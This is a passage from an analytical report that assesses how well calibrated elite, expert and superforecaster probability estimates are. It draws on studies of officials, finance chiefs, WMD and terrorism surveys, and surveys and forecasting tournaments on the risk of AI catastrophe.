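Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, tested 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. They were studying at four institutions, including the US National War College. Over 90% of most classes took part, so self-selection had little effect on the results. Participants estimated the probability that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, for example that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Most statements were about current facts, and some were forecasts.

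Statements that officials gave a 90% chance of being true were true 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. When officials were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. They were more overconfident in their forecasts than in their judgments about current facts, although the forecasting questions may have been harder.

Friedman also gave each official a *Brier score*, which is the average of the squared differences between the stated probabilities and the truth (1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one). Lower scores are better. An official who says 90% scores 0.01 if the statement is true and 0.81 if it is false. Someone who says 50% scores 0.25 either way. Since the officials' 90% statements were true only 57% of the time, their average score on those statements was about

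0.57 × 0.01 + 0.43 × 0.81 ≈ 0.35

which is much worse than they would have done by saying 50%. Over all questions the average official scored 0.280, and 68% of them would have done better by answering 50% every time.

The officials gave higher probabilities to statements that were more likely to be true, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit of this knowledge. This is mildly encouraging for risk rankings, which need only the order, but it suggests that asking for percentages may not be enough to improve elite risk surveys.

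Seniority and professional incentives didn't seem to help. According to Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025), the officials were about as overconfident as 775 members of the public who took one of the same surveys online, and Friedman has found similar overconfidence among students and financial professionals. A short warning helped a little. Officials randomly chosen to spend about two minutes reading about their predecessors' overconfidence before they began scored 0.274 on average, compared with 0.291 for the rest (lower is better), but they still did worse than a person who always says 50%.

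Officials put less effort into answering a survey than into a real decision, so the main limitation of Friedman's study is that it measured their intuitions rather than their considered advice. This is almost an advantage for judging elite risk surveys, because executives who rate 33 global risks in one sitting are probably relying on intuition too.

### Correcting for overconfidence

Friedman advises officials to treat their 90% judgments as closer to 60%, and their 10% judgments as closer to 40%. Applying this to AI would be a mistake, because an executive who gave AI catastrophe a 10% chance would have to raise her estimate to almost 40% to correct for being too sure it wouldn't happen.

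The advice to move answers towards 50% works for statements that are true about as often as they are false. In one part of the study, Friedman showed half of the officials a statement and the other half its opposite. For example, half judged whether Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS, and the other half judged whether ISIS had killed more. One statement in each pair had to be true, so half of the statements were true, and moving an overconfident answer towards 50% usually improved it. If the officials had been judging a long list of possible disasters, few of which ever happen, moving their answers towards 50% would have made most of them worse. Overconfident estimates should move towards the base rate, and there is no agreed base rate for AI catastrophe.

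On the paired statements, respondents also tended to believe whatever the question proposed. Their average probabilities for a statement and its opposite added up to 110% instead of 100%, and the total was above 100% for 244 of the 280 questions. Friedman suggests that people find it easier to imagine how something could be true than how it could be false. A survey that asks for the chance of an AI catastrophe may therefore get a higher estimate of the risk than one that asks for the chance of avoiding it. An organiser could measure the effect by giving each wording to half of the panel.

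### Finance chiefs and the stock market

Chief financial officers, who have more practice with numbers than most officials, were also too confident in their stock market forecasts. *Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013) used 40 quarterly surveys of American finance executives from 2001 to 2011. Respondents predicted the return over the next year on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. They also gave a low figure that they thought the return had a 10% chance of falling below, and a high figure that they thought it had a 10% chance of rising above. The actual return should have fallen between the two figures 80% of the time, but did so only 36.3% of the time.

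The ranges were too narrow. They averaged 14.5 percentage points wide, but a range containing the middle 80% of actual one-year returns would have been 42.2 points wide. Only 3.4% of respondents gave a range that wide.

The study has 13,346 one-year forecasts but far fewer independent outcomes, because everyone who answered in the same quarter was predicting the same return. A single event like the 2008 crash could therefore make hundreds of forecasts wrong at once, and it did. But bad luck can't fully explain the misses, since even in the calmest quarters only 59% of returns fell inside the executives' ranges. The response rate was 5% to 8%, so the executives who answered may not have been typical.

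A follow-up paper, *The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020), found that finance chiefs' forecasts were accurate on average. They expected the market to return about 5% a year, and it did. But they underestimated how far returns in a single year could depart from the average. Their ranges implied a standard deviation of 5.5 percentage points, compared with 17.1 in the actual returns.

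This matters most for extreme events, because someone can estimate the average return correctly and still treat a crash as practically impossible. If returns follow a bell curve with an average of 5% and a standard deviation of 5.5 points, the chance that the market loses at least a quarter of its value in a year is about one in 40 million. With a standard deviation of 17.1 points, the chance is about one in 25.

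Executives could make the same mistake about AI. If they think mainly about what AI will probably do and allow too little for surprises, they will underestimate the chance of a catastrophe. Friedman's paired statements suggest that people tend to overestimate that chance when a question names the catastrophe. It is hard to know which error is larger, so knowing that executives are overconfident isn't enough to tell whether their estimates of AI catastrophe are too high or too low.

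### Why executives know their own firms better

Executives do much better when they forecast their own business. *Surveying Business Uncertainty* (Altig, Barrero and colleagues, 2019) followed about 1,750 American firms and found that executives' expectations of growth strongly predicted actual growth. Executives who said they were more uncertain also made larger errors, so they had some idea of how reliable their forecasts were.

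In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein offered an explanation for such differences. Kahneman was known for documenting errors of judgment, and Klein for studying professionals such as fire commanders, who often make good decisions in seconds. They agreed that people develop skilled intuition only when their environment has regular patterns and they get enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn them. They also agreed that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, because people can feel sure of themselves even when neither condition is met.

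A company's sales meet both conditions fairly well. This month's orders usually resemble last month's, and the manager soon finds out whether a forecast was right. The stock market provides feedback just as promptly, but it has few patterns that a forecaster can use. Many finance chiefs answered the survey repeatedly, and Boutros and colleagues found that the feedback helped them little. When the market ended up outside an executive's range, the next range was only about two percentage points wider. By the ninth miss, executives had stopped widening their ranges.

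Managers can be overconfident about their own firms as well as about the market. In *The micro and macro of managerial beliefs*, Barrero (2022) found that managers' sales forecasts were not too optimistic on average, but that they underestimated how much sales would vary and expected recent good or bad news to continue. Ben-David and colleagues also found that finance chiefs who gave narrow ranges for the market gave narrow ranges for their own firms' projects. Familiarity with a firm seems to improve managers' central forecasts more than their sense of what could go wrong.

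Professional intelligence analysts have a mixed record. Friedman describes a study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian analysts, who were underconfident, and one of 199 American judgments about the spread of nuclear weapons, which were overconfident at first but improved over time. These analysts specialise in a subject and usually have colleagues who check their work. Their results suggest that overconfidence is not inevitable, but few respondents to elite risk surveys answer under these conditions.

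Forecasting an AI catastrophe meets neither of Kahneman and Klein's conditions, because no such catastrophe has happened. An executive at an AI company may have excellent intuitions about whether a model will be ready by June but no skill in judging whether AI will permanently take control from humans.

### The Lugar survey

The closest precedents for estimates of AI catastrophe are elite forecasts of other disasters that had happened very rarely or never. In late 2004 and early 2005, Richard Lugar, the chairman of the US Senate's foreign relations committee, sent questions about weapons of mass destruction to 132 experts he respected. Eighty-five replied, including former defence secretaries, generals, weapons inspectors and scholars. Lugar (2005), in *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses*, published these estimates for the following ten years:

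| Event within ten years | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Attack with a nuclear explosion, anywhere in the world | 29.2% | 20% |
| Major biological terrorist attack with numerous deaths | 32.6% | 20% |
| Major chemical terrorist attack with numerous deaths | 30.5% | 15% |
| Radioactive "dirty bomb" affecting a major part of a city | 39.8% | 40% |

None of these attacks had happened by 2024, according to *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Booker, Baxter and Scouras, 2024).

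Individual answers varied widely around the averages. On the nuclear question, they ranged from 0% to 100%. Four of the 79 respondents answered 100%, and without them the average would have fallen from 29.2% to about 25%. Thirteen people gave an answer from 50% to 59%, but only one gave an answer in the forties and one in the sixties. Booker and colleagues infer that many experts chose exactly 50%. People sometimes say "fifty-fifty" when they mean that they have no idea, and such answers raise the average when the rest of the panel thinks an event unlikely.

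The choice of panel may also have raised the estimates. Lugar had co-written the law that paid for securing and dismantling Soviet weapons, and he wanted to strengthen such efforts. Of the 84 experts who answered a question about their country's non-proliferation spending, 66 said it was too low and none said it was too high. People who think a danger is small are less likely to spend their careers on it, which is also a problem for surveys of AI safety leaders.

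Lugar warned that his survey was not a scientific poll. Booker and colleagues found that most documents citing it ignored the warning and took the numbers at face value.

### Another 11 September

Around the same time, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, and *Foreign Policy* magazine were running the Terrorism Index, a survey of more than 100 American national security experts. In spring 2006, more than eight in ten said an attack on the scale of 11 September was likely within ten years. In the next round, which ended in January 2007, 64% thought such an attack was likely or certain in the United States within five years, and 82% within ten (Center for American Progress, *The Terrorism Index*). The ten-year share was still above 80% in the August 2007 results, but had fallen to 71% in the 2008 results (Center for American Progress 2008).

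No such attack followed. The United States has not suffered another attack on a similar scale since 2001, according to the Atlantic Council's *In the age of great power competition, the threat of another 9/11*. In September 2026, Hoffman's *Twenty-Five Years After 9/11, the United States Is Unprepared* still described 11 September as the worst terrorist attack on American soil.

The 82% is the share of experts who called an attack likely, not the probability of an attack. If every expert had put the chance at 55%, the share could have been 100%. The Center for American Progress blurred this distinction by writing in a press release headline that the survey "Predicts Another 9/11-Scale Attack Within the Next Decade". Still, experts who called an attack likely presumably put its chance above 50%, so most of this panel was more pessimistic about terrorism than Lugar's panel was about a nuclear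 attack.

The four surveys' errors are also not fully independent. The surveys covered nearly the same ten years, and many of the same people answered in 2006 and 2008. Several respondents, including Ashton Carter, who later became US defence secretary, had also answered Lugar's questions.

In 2008, 85% of the panel also expected a smaller attack like those in Madrid and London. That forecast is harder to score. The London bombers killed 52 people in 2005, and a gunman who declared loyalty to Islamic State killed 49 in Orlando in 2016. A scorer could reasonably count Orlando as a similar attack or exclude it because the method was so different.

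### How little one non-event proves

It is tempting to conclude that Lugar's experts greatly exaggerated the danger. Suppose one forecaster had given a nuclear attack a 29% chance and another had given it 3%. The first thought there was a 71% chance that the ten years would pass without an attack, and the second thought there was a 97% chance. The likelihood ratio in favour of the second is therefore

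0.97 ÷ 0.71 ≈ 1.4

An observer who had trusted the two equally would now give the second only a 58% chance of having the better estimate, even though one estimate was almost ten times the other.

Booker and colleagues reach a similar result with a different method. They treat the spread of the experts' answers as a starting belief about the risk, then update it to reflect a decade without an attack. Answers near 100% lose most of their weight and low answers gain some, but the average falls only from 29.2% to 23.2%. They offer this as an illustration because they doubt the survey's quality. Elsewhere they call the experts' predictive ability poor, which seems too harsh for the nuclear question, because when a well-calibrated panel gives a 29% chance of an attack, no attack should occur about seven times in ten.

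The four experts who said 100% were certainly wrong. High estimates also become easier to check when people repeat them every year. Arms Control Wonk (2007) quotes the physicist Richard Garwin, who put the chance of a nuclear explosion in the next year at 20%, though he added that it could be 10%. The blog's critic pointed out that 20% a year implies a nearly 90% chance over ten years, and thought the true annual figure was about a tenth of Garwin's. The chance of getting from 2007 to 2024 without an explosion would have been 0.8¹⁷, or about 2%, at a constant risk of 20% a year, and 0.98¹⁷, or about 71%, at 2% a year. Going those 17 years without an explosion was therefore about 30 times as likely under the critic's figure. But Garwin was speaking only about the next year, so this is stronger evidence against a constant 20% risk than against his estimate.

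The Hill published an article on why no "mega-terrorist" attack had hit the United States since 2001, and whether the country had just been lucky. As with Y2K, precautions may be part of the explanation, since the United States reorganised its security agencies and spent heavily on preventing attacks in the years after 2001.

### What a run of forecasts would show

A long series of forecasts would separate the two forecasters much better. Suppose they disagree in the same way about ten unrelated disasters, with one saying 29% each time and the other 3%, and none of the ten happens. The likelihood ratio in favour of the second is

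(0.97 ÷ 0.71)¹⁰ ≈ 23

If one of the ten disasters happened, the ratio in favour of the second forecaster would drop to 1.7, because the first thought each disaster almost ten times as likely as the second did. If three happened, the evidence would favour the first by about 100 to 1.

Non-events count as separate evidence only if the disasters are unrelated, and the four attacks in Lugar's survey were not. Terrorist groups that failed to get nuclear material may have failed to get dangerous germs for the same reasons. If the attacks were independent, the experts' average estimates would imply only a 20% chance of avoiding all four for ten years. Lugar thought the combined risk was as high as 70%, which leaves a 30% chance of avoiding them all. So the absence of all four attacks is only moderate evidence that the panel was too pessimistic.

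Lugar also asked how many more countries would get nuclear weapons, and the answers are a better test. The average answer for the next ten years was four, but only North Korea got them, with its first test in 2006. If countries acquire weapons independently and at a steady rate, there would be at most one new nuclear state about 9% of the time when the expected number is four, and about 74% of the time when it is one. The result therefore favours a forecast of one over a forecast of four by 8 to 1, several times as much as the absence of a nuclear attack favours the lower forecast. The true ratio is probably smaller, because one country's bomb can prompt its neighbours to build their own.

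These results suggest that security elites after 2001 overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons and the risk of spectacular terrorism. The September 11 attacks had killed almost 3,000 people, and the ease of imagining a repeat may have affected their judgment. But estimates of such risks have never agreed well enough to provide a reliable standard. Scouras reports in *Framing the Questions* that analysts' estimates of the risks of nuclear war and nuclear terrorism differ widely.

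One way to judge whether to trust an executive's estimate of AI catastrophe is to ask her for probabilities of many smaller events that will be settled within a year or two. Inaccurate answers would be a reason to give her estimate little weight, though accurate ones would not prove that she can judge a catastrophe, because the smaller events, unlike an AI catastrophe, have precedents.

### War within a year

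In the United Nations survey of 2026, 36% of respondents expected large-scale war within one year. The outcome is not yet known, but the year will be over by the end of 2027 at the latest. Scorers may still disagree about which wars count as large-scale.

This figure is also a share of people, not a probability. Suppose the 36% each put the chance of war at 60% and everyone else puts it at 5%. The panel's average probability is then 0.36 × 60 + 0.64 × 5, or about 25%. If the 36% put it at 90% and the others at 40%, the average is 58%. Both panels would produce the same 36% figure, but a year without war would count more against the second. The UN could make its next survey much easier to score by asking each respondent for a percentage and including several other events whose outcomes will be known within the year.

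## Do AI researchers and trained forecasters give better estimates?

AI researchers and people with good forecasting records have both estimated the probability that AI will wipe out humanity, so executives' rankings deserve less weight than they would if no other estimates existed. The researchers' and forecasters' typical estimates differ roughly tenfold, and it is hard to tell which group is closer to the truth.

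### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

In October 2023, AI Impacts offered $50 each to around 20,000 researchers to take a survey. All had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals, and about 15% took part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports the answers of these 2,778 people.

One question asked respondents to assume that machines would someday do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for "extremely bad" was 5% and the mean was 9%. Each respondent also received one of three more direct questions, chosen at random:

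| Probability of | Answers | Median | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Humans' inability to control advanced AI causing the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances causing it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The mean answer to the first of these was 16.2%, more than three times the 5% median, because some researchers gave very high figures. Five people who answered 0%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 55% would produce the same median and mean. The median describes a researcher in the middle of the field, while the most worried people have much more influence on the mean.

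Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of this group still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

The answers are now three years old. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 it still described the results as "coming soon". Sandle (2026) reported in November, in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, that more than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, Grace and colleagues had asked which rate of progress would make researchers most optimistic about humanity's future, and 35% chose a slower rate and 39% a faster one. Opinion has probably moved towards caution, though the questions and panels differ. Neither result estimates the probability of catastrophe, since a researcher could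 want to slow down because of lost jobs, or because a 1% chance of extinction seems too high.

### Who answered and who didn't

Some researchers objected to the survey's questions as well as its panel. Thomas Dietterich, who declined to take part, told Scientific American that not every researcher accepts the assumption that machines will outperform humans at everything. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the questions never specified how AI would cause extinction. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out that the survey left out the main conferences on AI ethics. She had ignored her invitation, and suspected that the people who answer such emails are more junior or more eager to be heard.

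Mitchell worried about junior researchers, but Grace and colleagues found that seniority had little effect on estimates of extremely bad outcomes. They also found similar opinions at the four venues they added in 2023 and the two they had used before, but none of the six specialises in ethics, so this comparison doesn't answer Mitchell's other objection.

The most serious possible bias is that people who fear AI were more likely to reply. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by describing the topic in its invitation only as "the future of AI progress." About 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any, and they could see only three pages, the last of which mentioned extinction. AI Impacts also separately examined respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was also 5%, so people who had thought more about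 the subject can't have produced the overall median on their own.

Researchers who can barely remember thinking about the question give the same median as everyone else, 5%. This is good evidence against the claim that activists took over the survey, but it does less to support the estimate itself, which may not depend much on the researchers' knowledge of AI.

Nor can any check on the respondents fully account for the 85% who never answered. On the question about long-run outcomes, 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least 5%. For the median of everyone invited to fall below 5%, the share among non-respondents would have to be lower than

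(0.50 − 0.15 × 0.58) ÷ 0.85 ≈ 0.49

If people who replied and people who didn't differed by nine or ten percentage points, the median might be 2% or 3%. Only a much larger difference would bring it close to zero.

### Answers that don't fit together

Loss of control is only one way AI could end humanity, so extinction from loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from AI of any kind. Yet researchers asked about loss of control gave a median of 10%, while those asked about AI in general gave 5%. These medians exaggerate the difference between the groups. People favour round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once more than half of them answer 10% or more. That share was 51% for the question about loss of control and 47% for the general one, a gap that chance could explain. Naming a specific danger may also have made it easier to imagine, as it seems to have done for the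 officials in Friedman's study.

The researchers' forecasts of progress contain a much larger inconsistency. Together they gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than humans by 2047, but they gave the same chance for every *occupation* only by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The wording of the question also affected forecasts of the same event. For tasks, people who were given a probability and asked for the year put the 50% point 17 years away, while those who were given years and asked for probabilities put it 34 years away.

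Grace and colleagues report these problems, and AI Impacts lists inconsistency first among the survey's weaknesses. AI Impacts also discusses a more extreme case from another study. Some people in that study saw examples of rare events, such as a one in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". They gave probabilities of extinction nearly a million times lower than people who answered in per cent.

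AI Impacts doubts that most people who say 5% really mean one in many thousands, which would make the survey's headline figure worthless. A researcher who thinks the chance is 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would choose 0 or 1, not 5. People who had thought a lot about the subject also gave similar or somewhat higher answers, but their answers should have been lower if more thought revealed that they really believed the chance was tiny. Both points are persuasive for AI researchers, who use probabilities in their work, but less so for executives. A survey that asks a Davos panel for percentages should ask half of it for odds instead.

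### The persuasion tournament

AI researchers know about AI but have no special training in forecasting. *Superforecasters* are people who have predicted world events a few months or years ahead with unusual accuracy, usually without expertise in the subject.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought superforecasters and specialists together. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part in four stages over four months. They could earn rewards for accurate forecasts and for reasons that made others' forecasts more accurate.

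Grace and colleagues list the median estimates of the chance that AI will drive humanity extinct by 2100, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Group | Median | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10% to 0.75% |
| Specialists in nuclear and biological risks | 2% | 1.00% to 4.03% |
| Specialists in AI | 3% | 0.49% to 10.00% |
| General experts on existential risk | 4.75% | 1.9% to 14.0% |

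The interval for the AI specialists is very wide because there were few of them. The 3% is also not directly comparable with the 5% from the 2023 survey, because that survey's question included permanent disempowerment and had no deadline in two of its three versions.

The superforecasters' median odds are about 1 to 262 and the AI specialists' are about 1 to 32, an eightfold difference. Months of argument hardly reduced it. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, write that neither side "materially moved the other's views", despite incentives to share their best arguments. People who trust each other's judgment and pool everything they know should end up closer together. These participants evidently either gave little weight to each other's opinions or disagreed about what the same facts implied.

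The Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller study to find the cause of the disagreement, using 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk. The concerned group, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Together, the two groups looked for questions that would have answers by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most.

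Raising a sceptic's estimate from 0.12% to 20% would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 208, because the odds would have to rise from 1:832 to 1:4. If each new discovery were twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one, the sceptic would need nearly eight independent discoveries. A few years of surprising discoveries might provide that many, but a single dramatic incident wouldn't.

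### Scoring the tournament

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* compares the forecasts with the outcomes. Both groups underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters underestimated it more. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to the AI progress that occurred.

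| Test | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The likelihood ratio in favour of the specialists on the Olympiad alone is 8.6 ÷ 2.3, or 3.7. The four tests aren't independent, since the same advances in language models raised all four scores. If the four results count as a single piece of evidence, the combined ratio is between two and four. If the tests were independent, multiplying their ratios would give about 65, which would be strong evidence that the specialists understood AI progress better.

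The specialists' advantage disappeared on other subjects. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, especially the specialists. They expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and specialists answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. One explanation is that specialists tend to expect rapid change in whatever they study. This would have made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for carbon capture. It would also raise their estimates of catastrophe, whether or not they knew anything that superforecasters didn't.

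Individual forecasters in both groups were less accurate than a formula that assumed nothing would change and another that continued the current trend, though they were much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. Taking the median of many participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. This gave weak evidence that medians beat the no-change formula, but not that they beat the trend formula. The improvement supports using group medians and is one argument for large elite surveys, provided that they ask for forecasts.

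The institute's most important result for AI catastrophe is that participants' accuracy on the settled questions had close to zero correlation with their estimates of each long-term risk it examined. Readers therefore can't use participants' accuracy so far to decide whether to believe the 0.38% or the 3% estimate.

### A monthly panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a monthly survey by the Forecasting Research Institute that tracks the beliefs of experts, including computer scientists and economists, as well as industry leaders, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. It is especially useful for studying elite opinion because, unlike the World Economic Forum's survey, it requires members with policy backgrounds to give numbers.

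The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports on the round held from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Panelists estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's people die within five years. They gave estimates for two possible worlds. In the "slow" one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, and in the "rapid" one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

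| Median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

This definition is close to the first half of this report's definition of AI catastrophe, but it leaves out a permanent loss of human control that kills few people. The median expert attributed about 30% of the total risk of such a catastrophe to AI in the slow world and about two-thirds in the rapid one, so the estimates can't be dismissed as general pessimism.

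Experts and superforecasters agreed more about smaller disasters. Asked whether AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, the median expert gave a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. A panel can therefore think that a serious AI accident is likely and an AI catastrophe unlikely, which a single severity score hides.

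The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the panel's answers from the summer of 2025 with those from the following spring. Panelists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. The average expert's rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the average superforecaster's from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap between them. Watching AI improve for nine months seems to have brought the two groups closer on its importance, although four months of debate in 2022 had barely changed their views on its dangers.

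Even so, the updates may be too small. In April and May 2026, the median expert expected that by the end of the year the best AI system would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey began. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the evaluator METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a similar problem in an earlier round. The median expert expected AI to reach 33% on a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030, but soon after that survey closed, a model had already scored 33% on one version of the test.

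Other forecasts of AI progress have been more accurate. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked 32 milestones from AI Impacts' 2016 survey and judged the researchers' predictions "just right" overall. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* found that the combined forecast in an open survey about 2025 was about right on AI tests, too low on revenue growth and too high on how much the public would care about AI. How accurate forecasts look depends heavily on the period and on who volunteers, since people who fill in a survey about AI tests for fun probably follow the subject closely.

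One widely repeated result from the panel was wrong. *Introducing LEAP* said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal points out that the question had asked what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match. A panelist who was certain that 23% of colleagues would choose "rapid" and that they would be wrong could have given the same answer. The institute corrected its summary, but the mistake shows that even professionals can misread a survey that asks for percentages.

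### Company leaders and their interests

Leaders of AI companies may forecast progress better than outsiders because they can see unreleased models and planned spending. But they also have an incentive to sound confident, since optimism attracts investors and staff. And when progress is very fast, a leader who always predicts fast progress will score well without any special insight.

When the subject is catastrophe, chief executives have reasons both to play down the risk and to stress it. Admitting to a high risk invites lawsuits and regulation, but rules that bind every company may suit the ones already in front. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes leaders who fear losing control if they press ahead and falling behind if they slow down. Many of them therefore ask governments, rivals and outside institutions to restrain everyone at once.

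In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, among them OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement warning of "a real risk" that AI development will accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. Since slowing this research could cost their employers money, their warning is more credible than a sales pitch. But signing required little sacrifice, because they didn't ask their own companies to stop first, and the list of names doesn't show how many colleagues read the statement and disagreed.

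### From progress to catastrophe

Being right about progress does help with estimating catastrophe, because the risk depends on how capable AI becomes. The panel's answers show roughly how much. Take a panelist who agrees with the median expert that the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid, and who ignores the possibilities in between. If she puts the chance of rapid progress at 10%, her overall estimate is

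0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 10% = 2.8%

Then she learns that she has been underestimating AI and raises the chance of rapid progress to 50%. Her estimate slightly more than doubles, to 6%. If she were certain of rapid progress, it would rise only to 10%.

By this reasoning, superforecasters who underestimated the speed of AI progress should raise their estimates of catastrophe, and the specialists' 3% estimate is a little more credible than it was in 2022. But this correction is too small to explain the gap between estimates of 0.12% and 20%. Most of that disagreement must be about whether very capable AI would pursue harmful goals and whether anyone could stop it. In the 2026 round, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to act before a catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity, a question on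 which scores on mathematics tests provide almost no evidence.

Company leaders' inside knowledge is of limited help in estimating the risk of an AI catastrophe. Knowing next year's models may help them predict next year's revenue, but the behaviour of governments, rivals and future AI systems is outside their experience too.

### Are such probabilities usable at all?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that neither AI researchers nor trained forecasters have a sound basis for their estimates. An insurer can count past accidents, but no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI. An astronomer can calculate the chance of an asteroid strike from the laws of physics, but no comparable theory covers AI. That leaves personal judgment, which in their view amounts to a feeling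 expressed as a number. They add that forecasters can't demonstrate skill at predicting such rare events, so a good record on elections doesn't make their estimates of AI risk more credible. They also argue that a democratic government that restricts people's freedom should be able to justify doing so with more than estimates that reasonable people can reject.

In a reply to this kind of criticism published by AI Impacts, Katja Grace, who leads its surveys, accepts that the researchers' answers are probably not reliable forecasts but gives two reasons to collect them. First, the surveys showed that some people who work in AI worry about extinction, which people used to deny. Second, she argues that governments can't avoid guessing, since a decision to leave a technology alone depends on a guess about its dangers just as much as a decision to regulate it does, and that the guesses of thousands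 of well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever is in charge.

The two sides disagree less than it seems, because Grace also thinks the surveys should lead to careful analysis of the risk before anyone acts on the exact numbers. They mainly disagree about what to do until then, which matters more for some policies than for others. Suppose a safety measure would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth. With eight billion people alive, it would save about 3 million lives on average if the risk is 0.38%, and 24 million if it is 3%. If the measure costs a few billion dollars, it is worth taking at either figure. If it would delay medicines that could save 10 million people, the choice depends on which estimate is better, and Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the forecasts aren't reliable enough to settle such a choice.

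Their argument applies with more force to elite risk surveys, whose severity scores aren't even probabilities.

### How events could check each source

| Source | What events can check | What no short-term result will show |
|---|---|---|
| Elite risk surveys | Little, unless organisers ask for probabilities | What probability the panel had in mind |
| AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | Dates for 39 tasks, most of them expected by 2033 | Whether the 5% for extinction or disempowerment is too high |
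| Tournament participants (Forecasting Research Institute) | A further set of questions in 2030 | Whether 0.38% or 3% is closer for extinction |
| Monthly panel (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI test scores each year; an AI disaster with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | Whether a far larger catastrophe is as unlikely as it expects |
| Company leaders | Revenue, and dated predictions about their own models | Whether they would see a loss of control coming |

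The monthly panel offers the quickest feedback, because it covers many near-term events and the same people answer repeatedly. It is also the only one of these sources with a question about a real AI disaster that could be settled fairly soon. The median expert gave such an event a 62% chance of happening by the end of 2050 and, if it does happen, a 25% chance of happening by 2031. Together, these imply about a 16% chance by 2031.

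Participants in the tournament estimated the chance that Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, will say by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put it at 1% and specialists at 9%. If he says so, the likelihood ratio will be 9 in the specialists' favour, and if he doesn't, it will be 99 ÷ 91, or about 1.09, in the superforecasters' favour. Either result will be evidence about which group better foresaw the arrival of powerful AI, but it won't settle the argument, ongoing since 2022, about whether that AI would kill everyone.

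## How much should a survey result change an estimate?

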